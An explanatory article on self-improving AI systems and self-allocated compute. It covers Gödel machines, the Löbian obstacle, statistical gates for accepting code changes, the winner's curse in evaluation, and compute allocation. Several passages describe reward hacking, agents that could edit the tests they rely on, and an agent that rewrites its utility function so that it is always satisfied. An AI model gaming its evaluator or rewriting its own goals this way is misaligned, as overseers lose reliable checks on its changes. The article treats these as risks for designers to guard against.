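# Self-improving software and self-allocated compute: what AI systems need to improve their own code and resource use

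## What it means for software to improve itself and to set its own compute budget

Self-improving software changes the code, instructions, tools or learned parameters that shape its own later behaviour. Self-allocated compute means that an AI system, rather than a person, decides how much processing capacity each task, experiment or model receives. The two depend on each other because a system uses compute to test whether a change to its code is an improvement, and many useful changes reduce the compute needed for the next task.

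Some of this is already routine inside AI companies. In May 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

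### Models, scaffolds, agents and compute

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. A training program runs the model over huge amounts of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions.

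On its own, a model produces only text. The scaffold (also called a "harness") is the ordinary program around it, which supplies the standing instructions, keeps notes between sessions, passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back. A model with a scaffold that lets it take many steps towards a goal is an agent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-modification means a durable change to θ, Σ or both. The conversation so far and the half-finished plan belong to neither, because they are temporary state that the agent typically drops when the task ends.

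Compute is processing capacity, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time, tokens or money. AI developers use it mainly for training the final model, for experiments that try out ideas, and for inference, which means running finished models. In one Anthropic project, Claude-powered agents working on an open problem in AI safety used about $18,000 of compute over 800 cumulative hours, or roughly $22 an hour.

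Better software reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Researchers call this an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### The layers a system can change

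An agent can try to improve itself or its successor at several levels. The testing times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Layer | What it contains | Time to test a change | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and memory | Standing instructions and stored notes, in plain text | Minutes | Yes, if the scaffold saves the text for later tasks |
| Tools | Programs the agent can call | Minutes, on cases with known answers | As long as the tool stays available |
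| Scaffold code | Logic that divides up tasks, retries failures and checks results | Minutes to hours, over a batch of whole tasks | Until the next edit; restoring an old version is easy |
| Low-level chip code | "Kernels", short programs for operations such as multiplying matrices on a chip | Seconds to minutes: compare the output with a reference and time it | Until the chips or the model's design change |
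| Training code | The program that sets the weights | Hours on a small model, weeks or months at full size | The file lasts, but behaviour changes only in the next model trained with it |
| Weights | The model itself | Hours to days for a small adjustment, far longer for a new model | Yes, in every task and every copy |

Ren and colleagues mainly distinguish between changing an agent's scaffold and changing its weights. Scaffold edits are faster and easier to undo, while weight updates require much more compute and change the agent's behaviour broadly. An agent can edit its scaffold directly, much as a programmer edits a file. To change its weights, it usually produces examples, scores or critiques, which a separate training procedure uses to update them.

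*No Second Run* (2026), a technical report, describes self-improvement as a loop of four steps: propose a change, run it, measure the result, and update the system. Engineers can repeat this loop quickly when the change concerns data pipelines or infrastructure, because they can rerun a component that needs little compute. The loop is slowest for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, and developers can repeat it only a few times per project. They therefore try out training ideas on small models and hope the gains carry over, but this does not always happen. The method that Anthropic's agents found for their $18,000 worked well in the experiment but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

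### Lasting change and longer thinking

Current models can also often do better on a hard question by writing out more reasoning before they answer. This uses more tokens but doesn't change the model, so even after an hour of reasoning it is the same model at the next call. For this reason, *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement"), published in 2026 by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, makes inheritance its first test. Its second test is whether the improved version can continue the process of improvement. An agent that finds a better tool configuration, then waits for people to redesign the search and choose the next measure of success, has only done local optimisation.

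The distinction matters when interpreting test results. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and even how fast the whole field seems to be moving. If an agent rewrites its scaffold and its score goes up, but the new version makes ten attempts where the old one made one, some or all of the gain may come from the extra compute. The only way to find out is to compare the two versions at equal compute. Self-improvement and budget-setting can also overlap, since an agent may make a lasting change to its scaffold whose only effect is that it thinks longer about hard tasks.

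### Who decides where the compute goes

A model's training largely determines how long it reasons within a single answer. Developers set a ceiling, and many products let the user choose a level of effort. An agent working through a task with many steps has more control over how much compute it uses. It can read another file, retry a failed test or start helper agents until it reaches the limit that a person wrote into the scaffold.

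Researchers have normally decided how to divide compute across experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, classes this as a task for research scientists, like forming hypotheses and ranking ideas, and not as engineering, where AI systems gave the most help at the time. Some of these decisions have since been automated. AISI publishes a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Anthropic's agents went further and designed every experiment in their project, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

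In a data centre, scheduling software assigns jobs to machines automatically, following priorities and quotas set by engineers and managers. Executives decide how many chips to buy and how to divide them between training, experiments and paying customers. Outsiders know little about that division. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI labs often devote a large part of their compute to experiments, but they rank the split of research spending between staff, data, experimental compute and inference among the biggest unknowns in the field. So there is no public baseline for detecting whether AI systems have begun to influence how labs divide their compute.

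### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

The idea of self-improving machines predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also guessed that the first such machine would probably rely on vast artificial neural circuitry.

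The first half of the argument is nearly true by definition, but the second half needs the further premise that each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called a version of this premise the "proportionality thesis". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reprints the passage along with some thirty other attempts to define the subject. If ideas become harder to find as a field advances, or if some other input runs short, a machine could improve its successor without setting off an explosion.

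Programs that worked on themselves followed in the 1980s. EURISKO, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, treated its own problem-solving rules as data that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a person reading the output and removing unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is at the opposite extreme. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

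Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, using it from 2001 to describe how a "seed AI" would understand its own design, change it, and so become better at making further changes. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued in a December 2008 post that a process applied to itself should either flatline or take off, and that progress at a human pace is very unlikely. By 2013 Yudkowsky had reframed the issue as one of growth rates, asking how much new thinking ability a system gains from the thinking it puts in.

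### One term, several claims

Writers now use "RSI" for at least three things, all involving feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the uses in a note by two people who also co-wrote the economics paper. One group, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, counts any such feedback as RSI. A narrower use, which METR attributes to the researcher Nathan Lambert, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. AISI's primer likewise refers to full automation with no human intervention.

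Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic's staff still choose the goals. By the first definition, RSI has therefore been under way for some time. By the third, it has not happened, and Anthropic says so. The second depends on a growth rate, which can't be inferred from the share of code Claude writes. Progress could also slow in a fully automated laboratory as good ideas ran out, or speed up in one staffed by people, so the second and third definitions can disagree. In June 2026, the month of the Anthropic piece, Clark distinguished two senses of RSI in his newsletter: a "maximalist" one, in which a system designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs see their productivity compound.

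Self-improvement is hard to define partly because the meaning of "self" varies from case to case. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the word refers to. An agent that edits its own scaffold is one program changing itself. When Claude writes code that Anthropic's staff use to train a later Claude, what improves is closer to a company, with its chips, data and employees.

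Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI in their technical work and use "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. This is a much stronger claim than RSI in the loose sense, where AI improves AI in repeated rounds. Most of the evidence falls under the loose sense.

### What has to be in place

Good took for granted most of what has turned out to be difficult. Seven conditions affect whether a system can keep improving itself and use its compute well.

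1. The system must be able to make changes, which takes both the skill to write working code and permission to alter the relevant files. Older programs had to search through enormous spaces of low-level code or raw weights. Ren and colleagues credit language models with shrinking that search, because a model can read and revise instructions written in ordinary language.

2. It needs a trustworthy evaluator, the test or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. EURISKO had its user. Without an outside signal there is no reliable improvement, according to *No Second Run*, and with a weak one the loop starts to confirm its own errors. A system may also learn to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

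3. Verification has to be affordable. A kernel costs almost nothing to check and a pre-training method can cost a whole training run, so the same skill at proposing changes yields very different rates of progress at the two layers.

4. Later versions must inherit the gains. A scaffold tuned to the quirks of one model may be useless to the next, and then each release starts the work over.

5. Returns must not run out. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. AI research might escape the pattern if its products also do the research, but only if that feedback is strong enough.

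6. There has to be enough compute. If good ideas and experiments are strong complements, so that one is worth little without the other, a cleverer system with the same number of chips will soon be waiting for results.

7. Someone or something must judge what is worth spending on. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain in its choice of goals. Running an experiment now takes almost no staff time there but still uses compute, so a poor choice of experiment shows up mainly on the compute bill.

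## What theory requires before a program changes itself or decides what to spend

The Gödel machine sets the strictest standard for a program that edits itself, because it requires proof that a rewrite will help before making it. Hardly any real change to an AI system can meet that standard, so developers use tests instead. Tests use compute, so a theory of when a program should change itself must also address how much compute to use on testing.

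### A machine that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs. One acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, however poor, and the other searches for proofs. The machine can overwrite both.

The proof searcher works from axioms, statements the machine takes as given. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's memory, what the starting code is, how the environment may respond, and what resources each computation uses. They also define a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. In the standard version, it is the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

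The machine then proceeds as follows.

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, "switchprog", that would replace some or all of the current code.
2. It tries to prove a "target theorem": that running switchprog at a stated moment gives higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search.
3. If it finds a proof, it checks that the stated moment still lies ahead, waits for it, and hands control to switchprog.
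4. The new code runs. It may contain a different proof searcher, which then looks for the next rewrite.

The optimality result depends mainly on step 2. "Continuing the search" includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so proving that switching now is better also proves that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls the resulting change globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the chosen utility function, the axioms and the initial search method. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find an improvement.

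The utility function also accounts for the time the machine spends on proofs, which it could otherwise spend earning reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns reward by pressing a lever, but its starting algorithm has a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever. The machine doesn't need to know the exact utility of either course, only which is higher.

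The searcher divides its time among "proof techniques", small programs that output proofs, giving each a share that matches a probability set in advance. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in the third phase, two in the fourth and four in the fifth. Schmidhuber proves that the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable technique needs, where the constant is one divided by that technique's probability. If the technique is a string of 100 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, and all such strings are equally likely, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At a billion billion steps per second, that comes to about 40,000 years for a proof that takes a single step to write down. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher must first find a proof that justifies the replacement.

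### Why most useful changes have no proof

Suppose an agent considers adding "Run the tests before you submit" to its standing instructions. To prove that this raises its utility, it would need to derive how the sentence changes the output of a model with billions of weights, across all the tasks that users will send. A proof could at least specify the weights exactly, since they are numbers in a file, but nobody has axioms that describe how users behave.

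Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the same diagnosis in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The difficulty is modelling a complex learning system adequately and then proving something about it. Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a proof, because the axioms can include probabilities. Proof is more realistic for changes that make a program faster without altering its behaviour. An engineer can sometimes prove that two short programs compute the same function, and program-analysis tools routinely establish facts about ordinary code.

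Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some real improvements because it cannot prove them. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. Schmidhuber answers that such theorems concern infinite domains, while an actual machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life.

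Even without requiring proofs, no program can reliably decide which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that an automatic gate, a program that always returns "accept" or "reject" for a proposed change, cannot accept all real improvements and nothing else. They construct a candidate that runs a copy of the gate on the candidate's own code. The candidate then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help. If a randomized gate always halted and erred at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could simulate all its coin tosses and take the majority answer, which would give the perfect gate just ruled out.

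The theorem rules out a perfect gate, but a safe one is still possible. A gate that rejects every change never lets a bad one through, and a cautious gate can be useful even if it misses some good changes. Moser and colleagues also show that guarantees can be recovered by limiting the time for each evaluation and running every candidate on a finite list. The guarantee then covers only the score under that time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises this time-limited score and lowers the true one.

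### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even an agent that is good at proofs faces another difficulty in modifying itself. It would usually want to change a small part of itself and keep the rest, including its way of reasoning. It would then have to trust a successor that reasons as it does, which mathematical logic makes surprisingly hard.

Let T be the formal theory in which the agent checks proofs. Its successor will also act only on what it can prove in T. To approve the successor, the agent tries to prove in T that whatever T proves is true, meaning that "if T proves φ, then φ" holds for every statement φ. By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove this sentence for a given φ only if it already proves φ. When φ is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to saying that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is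 inconsistent. So the agent can establish full trust in its successor's reasoning only if T is inconsistent, which would make the agent's own proofs worthless.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrate the obstacle with a simple design. An untrusted "suggester" offers an action together with a proof that it is at least as good as a safe fallback. A verifier checks the proof in a formal theory T, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the fallback. A human designer can see that this is safe because the agent takes either the fallback or an action that is provably no worse. But the designer's argument includes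 the step "and we believe what T proves". The agent needs the same step to approve a successor of the same design, but it cannot take that step.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, Gödel machines face the problem twice. A machine can't verify that a successor with the same theory reasons soundly. It also can't easily prove that switching beats continuing, because continuing means running a machine whose consistency it can't establish. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so it might by luck approve the best possible action. This casts doubt on how often a proof in favor of switching will exist, but it doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has found one.

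The known solutions are partial. An agent can use a stack of theories, each strong enough to prove the one below it sound. If it starts at T₇ and each rewrite moves down a level, it reaches T₀ after seven rewrites and can justify no more by this argument. A better construction lets an agent justify rewrites indefinitely. It uses an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next sound, but only for a restricted class of statements, such as "up to step *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" in a computable environment.

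It is also dangerous for an agent to trust its next version too much. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed at some point, by anyone or anything. The agent concludes that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox, and a solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid it.

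Later work has looked for different logics. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the difficulty arises before the agent rewrites anything, because it can't affirm even that its present reasoning is sound. One possible response is to restrict which parts of its source code the agent may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself, and offers two replacements that avoid this.

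None of this stops a language-model agent from editing its scaffold, because the agent makes changes without requiring a proof. A weaker lesson may still apply by analogy, though the theorems don't prove it. If the same model writes and judges a change, a blind spot in the model affects both steps, so the agent's confidence is poor evidence that the change is sound.

A proof that a change is beneficial also assumes a fixed definition of benefit, which an agent that can rewrite everything might rewrite too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on this problem. An agent that judges possible futures by its current utility function has no reason to replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that judges them by the function it will have then gains by adopting one that is always satisfied. A third kind of agent, which leaves self-modification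 out of its predictions, can change its goals because it is indifferent to doing so.

### Testing in place of proof

Agents that rewrite their own code now mostly rely on benchmark scores, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof. These scores are estimates, and they are imprecise when the benchmark has few tasks.

Suppose an agent passes 36 of 60 test tasks, or 60%. The standard error, the typical distance between such a score and the agent's long-run pass rate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 0.063, or about 6 points. If a new version's long-run pass rate is 2 points higher and it is tested on a separate set of 60 tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 9 points, because both scores are noisy. The worse version will score higher in roughly four out of ten such comparisons.

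*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how many tasks a comparison needs. With a separate set of tasks for each version it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (variance of A + variance of B) / δ²

where δ is the gain to be detected. The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of noticing a real gain. Near a 60% pass rate each variance is about 0.24, so a 2-point gain requires 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.0004, or about 9,400 tasks per version. A 1-point gain requires four times as many.

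Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, because the difficulty of each task then largely cancels out. Only the tasks on which the two versions disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, about 1,950 shared tasks are enough to detect a 2-point gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured per-task variances between roughly 0.03 and 0.2 in experiments where models rewrote their own instructions, which implies about 600 to 3,900 tasks for the same gain.

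Sampling several answers to each question also helps, because a language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference on a 198-question test from 13.2 points to 7.5. The extra answers don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Repeated answers to the same question are also not independent evidence, and *evalci* (2026) warns that accounting for this can more than triple the standard errors.

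Many popular tests are too small to detect the gains people look for. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that on a test with 164 tasks, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance threshold if their results aren't paired task by task. A self-improving agent that gains a point or two per round could work on such a test for many rounds without anyone being able to tell which of its changes helped.

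### The best of many looks better than it is

Agents usually generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. This makes the problem worse, because the winner's score probably reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose 16 versions all have a true pass rate of 60%, and each is tested on its own 60 tasks. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about 71%. The apparent gain of 11 points is due entirely to chance.

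Real candidates do differ, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Let *s* be the spread of their true pass rates and *e* the standard error of the scores. If both are roughly normal and the errors are independent, the genuine share of the lead is s² / (s² + e²). With a true spread of 3 points and an error of 6.3, that is 9/49, or 18%. The winner of 16 will appear to lead the average candidate by about 12.4 points, but its true lead will be 2.3. Picking it was still the right decision, but reporting the score used to pick it is a mistake because that score overstates its true pass rate.

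Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect in practice, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models rewrote their own instructions for several rounds, producing four candidates at a time. Hu and Tang then compared the final score on the tasks used to choose among candidates with accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The Qwen2.5 models are small and old, but the score was also too high when the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction.

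Most of the candidates were bad. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace, and using a stronger proposer made little difference. When most proposals are harmful, a high score is even more likely to be luck.

Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and final versions on tasks never used for selection. With 64 such tasks, the average bias disappears, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. This scoring measures progress but doesn't stop the loop from accepting bad changes.

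### Rules for accepting a change

The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, keeps any change that scores higher than the current version. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on question-answering and programming tasks. On average, 45.59% of the changes the greedy rule accepted made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% of those accepted by the paper's own statistical gate.

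Gates of this kind work like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each task is a bet that the new version will do better than the old one. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. So a gate that accepts a change only when the stake reaches 40 will accept a useless change at most 2.5% of the time. It can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which an ordinary significance test doesn't allow.

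A self-improving system makes many such decisions, and small risks add up. Wu and colleagues set a total error budget for the whole run and assign part of it to each test. With a total of 5%, one of their schedules allows a 2.5% risk on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.045% on the tenth. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement then stays below 5%, however long the run lasts. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each on a toy numerical problem, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement when the only check was a quick screen on eight tasks.

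The guarantee requires a lot of data. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is always enough for a simple test that assumes only that scores have fixed limits. For an 80% chance of accepting a change with a true gain of 2 points, that size is about 51,000 paired results on the first test and 82,000 on the tenth. Sharper tests need fewer, but any schedule that caps the total risk of an open-ended run has to become stricter over time. Meanwhile, the available gains may be getting smaller.

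Gao and colleagues relax the requirement. Their gate limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss, rather than the chance of making even one such mistake, and each accepted change raises the error allowance for later ones. The designer also chooses how small a loss to tolerate. The relaxed gate lets more good changes through, but a series of tolerable losses can add up to a serious one. Statisticians who study updates to medical prediction models call this "bio-creep". The guarantee also assumes that the designer has corrected sufficiently for the bias from reusing the same test tasks.

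Researchers have not yet settled whether stricter gates lead to better agents. Gao and colleagues' method finished with the highest average gain of the gates they compared, at 24.84 points. In a pre-registered study with smaller models, Hu and Tang found that neither of the two stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. They suggest this may be because a version accepted by luck on a reused test has an inflated score there, which later candidates have to beat. The greedy rule may therefore be stricter in practice than it looks.

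All these guarantees depend on a part of the system that the agent can't edit. Wu and colleagues' design puts the evaluator, the access to test data, the acceptance rule and the record of used error budget in a protected layer, and changing that layer requires a separate justification. The Gödel machine could rewrite its own proof searcher because any rewrite came with a proof, but an agent that can edit the tests it relies on has no such protection.

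### What one more computation is worth

Between 1989 and 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of how a program should decide what to think about. They called it rational metareasoning. It treats a computation as an action, with a cost and an uncertain benefit. The benefit is that the program may choose better afterwards:

value of computation = expected value of the choice made after computing − value of the choice it would make now − cost of computing

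Suppose an agent has two possible fixes for a broken program. It gives the first a 70% chance of working and the second 60%, independently of each other. A working program is worth 10 units, and the agent can submit only once. If it submits now, it chooses the first fix and expects 7 units. If it tests the second fix before submitting, it has a 60% chance of finding that the fix works and getting 10 units. Otherwise it submits the first fix and expects 7. Testing therefore gives an expected 8.8 units, so the test is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.8 units.

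By this theory, information has value only when it could change a decision. If the second fix fails its test, testing the first has no value. The agent would learn whether the first fix works, but it has no other fix to submit.

The resulting stopping rule is to keep computing as long as some available computation is worth more than the time and resources it uses, and then act. An agent's options include reasoning longer, calling a tool, trying another approach or asking a person. A hard problem doesn't necessarily deserve more compute, because extra work on a hopeless task has no more value than extra work on a solved one.

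Applying the rule exactly is usually impossible, because working out the value of every possible computation is itself a computation, often a larger one. The Gödel machine avoids this regress in principle, because its utility function already accounts for the resources its search uses. Practical systems use estimates and commonly look only one step ahead. This can fail when computations are valuable only in combination. If an agent would need two bad test results to abandon its preferred option, a single test can't change the decision and appears worthless, so the agent never runs it.

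### Dividing a fixed budget

When several projects share a limited supply of compute and each has diminishing returns, the best division gives them equal marginal returns, so that one more chip-hour would add the same value to any of them. If it would add more to one project than to another, moving an hour from the second to the first would raise the total value.

Suppose a program has 100 chip-hours to divide between two projects. The first produces 30·ln(1 + x) units of value from x hours, and the second produces 10·ln(1 + y) from y hours. Their marginal returns are 30/(1 + x) and 10/(1 + y), which are equal when 1 + x is three times 1 + y. Since x + y = 100, x = 75.5 and y = 24.5.

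| Division of 100 chip-hours (first / second project) | Total value | Loss against the best |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5 / 24.5 (equal marginal returns) | 162.5 | none |
| 50 / 50 | 157.3 | 3% |
| 100 / 0 | 138.5 | 15% |
| 24.5 / 75.5 (the two projects mixed up) | 140.5 | 14% |

The equal split loses only about 3%, even though the first project is three times as valuable as the second. When returns diminish smoothly, a moderate error in the division loses little. Mixing up which project is more valuable loses more than four times as much as splitting equally. An allocator with poor estimates may therefore do better to split equally, and an AI system has to estimate quite well before its judgement outperforms a simple rule.

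The equal-returns rule can fail if returns come in jumps. Suppose a training run produces nothing useful with less than 80 chip-hours but a large gain with 80 or more. Its marginal return is zero at 50 hours, yet cutting its allocation would be a mistake if the full 80 hours were available. The allocator then has to compare whole plans rather than marginal returns.

Dividing compute among experiments also requires knowing how each experiment's results change with more compute, which nobody knows in advance. Successive halving, which Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh proposed in 2013, gathers this information as the experiments run. It gives every experiment a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for each remaining experiment and repeats.

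With 16 experiments and 64 chip-hours, each of the four rounds uses 16 chip-hours. All 16 experiments run for one hour, then eight run for two more, four for another four, and two for another eight. The last two experiments get 15 hours each in total. An equal split would have given every experiment four hours, including those that looked hopeless after the first hour.

The method assumes that early results predict later ones, so a training method that starts slowly but finishes best is likely to be eliminated in the first round. Hyperband, a 2018 method by Lisha Li and colleagues, hedges against this by running several versions of the procedure, some with many experiments on small initial budgets and some with few on large ones. Noise can also eliminate a good candidate when its early score comes from only a handful of tasks.

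### Letting projects bid for compute

A central allocator needs to know what every project could do with more compute. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for marketplace, which would leave that knowledge with the projects. Programs would own computing resources and trade them, with auctions for processor time and rent for storage.

The two projects above could each buy chip-hours until another hour would be worth less than its price. At a price p, the first project buys 30/p − 1 hours and the second buys 10/p − 1. Their demand adds up to 100 hours when p is about 0.39 units, and at that price they buy 75.5 and 24.5 hours. They reach the best split without either project revealing its curve.

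Researchers and companies have built such markets. Spawn, a system from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, auctioned idle time on office workstations in the early 1990s. Amazon has sold spare cloud capacity at variable prices since 2009, and can take the machines back at short notice.

Prices help only if bidders can estimate value, which is hard in research. A company that needs a payroll run by Friday knows what the run is worth, but the value of an experiment depends on its result, which isn't known in advance. A market doesn't correct bidders' estimates, so if the first project mistakenly took its own curve to be 10·ln(1 + x), the two projects would bid equally and get 50 hours each.

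Some of an experiment's value also goes to other teams. A failed experiment may save five other teams from trying the same thing, but the team that ran it would bid only what it was worth to that team. Within one organisation, somebody also has to decide how much money each bidder starts with, which settles much of the allocation before trading begins. AI agents would need a budget they can't raise themselves, since otherwise it wouldn't limit their spending.

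### When a test earns its cost

As with any other computation, an agent should test a proposed change only if the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the resources the test uses. The 5% threshold and 80% power in the sample-size formula don't follow from this principle. They are conventions that ignore how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose each task costs $1 to run and each success is worth $5. A change that raises the pass rate by 2 points is worth 10 cents per task. Testing it on 9,400 separate tasks per version costs $18,800, so the agent must complete 188,000 later tasks to recover that cost. If both versions run the same tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the test costs about $3,900 and the break-even point falls to 39,000 tasks. If only one candidate in five is a real improvement and every candidate gets the full test, the break-even point rises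 to about 195,000 tasks. The same change can therefore be worth testing for a product with millions of users but not for a tool that one team uses.

The right threshold for acceptance also depends on how good the proposals usually are. Hu and Tang derive it for one decision with independent errors. The agent should accept a proposal only when its measured gain exceeds −μ·e²/s², where μ is the average true effect of proposals, *s* is the spread of their true effects, and *e* is the standard error of the measured gain. If proposals are neutral on average, the threshold is zero, so accepting any positive measured gain (greedy acceptance) is the best rule even with a noisy test.

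Suppose the average proposal lowers the score by 2 points, and the true effects have a spread of 3 points. A test on 60 shared tasks with 10% disagreement has a standard error of about 4 points, so the threshold is 3.7 points. A conventional one-sided significance test at 5% would require 6.7 points and reject some good changes, while the greedy rule would accept many bad ones. But the formula accounts only for the current decision, and a gate based on it was among the rules that failed to beat greedy acceptance over Hu and Tang's full runs.

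An agent can also choose its test runs one at a time. Earlier self-improving agents ran each new version through a set of tasks immediately, even if it failed the early ones. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) lets the search choose at every step between making a new version and testing an existing one on one more task. To pick which version to test, the search draws a plausible pass rate for each from the results so far and takes the highest, so promising versions get more tests and weak ones stop using compute early.

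Wang and colleagues use a theorem to relate their method to Schmidhuber's, but the theorem assumes that proofs use none of the budget and that each self-modification uses exactly one unit. Schmidhuber's original machine had to use its own resources to search for proofs. The theorem therefore leaves out the resource use that the method was designed to reduce, and the case for the method's efficiency comes from experiments.

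### What only measurement can settle

The formulas need inputs that theory doesn't supply: how often a model proposes good changes, how much those changes differ, how quickly returns diminish, and how much harm a mistake does. These depend on the particular system and can change with the next model. A threshold tuned for a model that mostly proposes harmful changes will be too strict for a better one.

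A statistical guarantee also holds only for the kinds of tasks sampled in testing. A change that passed every test may still make the program worse if users start sending different work, or if the test measures the wrong thing, which a larger sample can't correct. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee lapses when the score or the mix of tasks changes.

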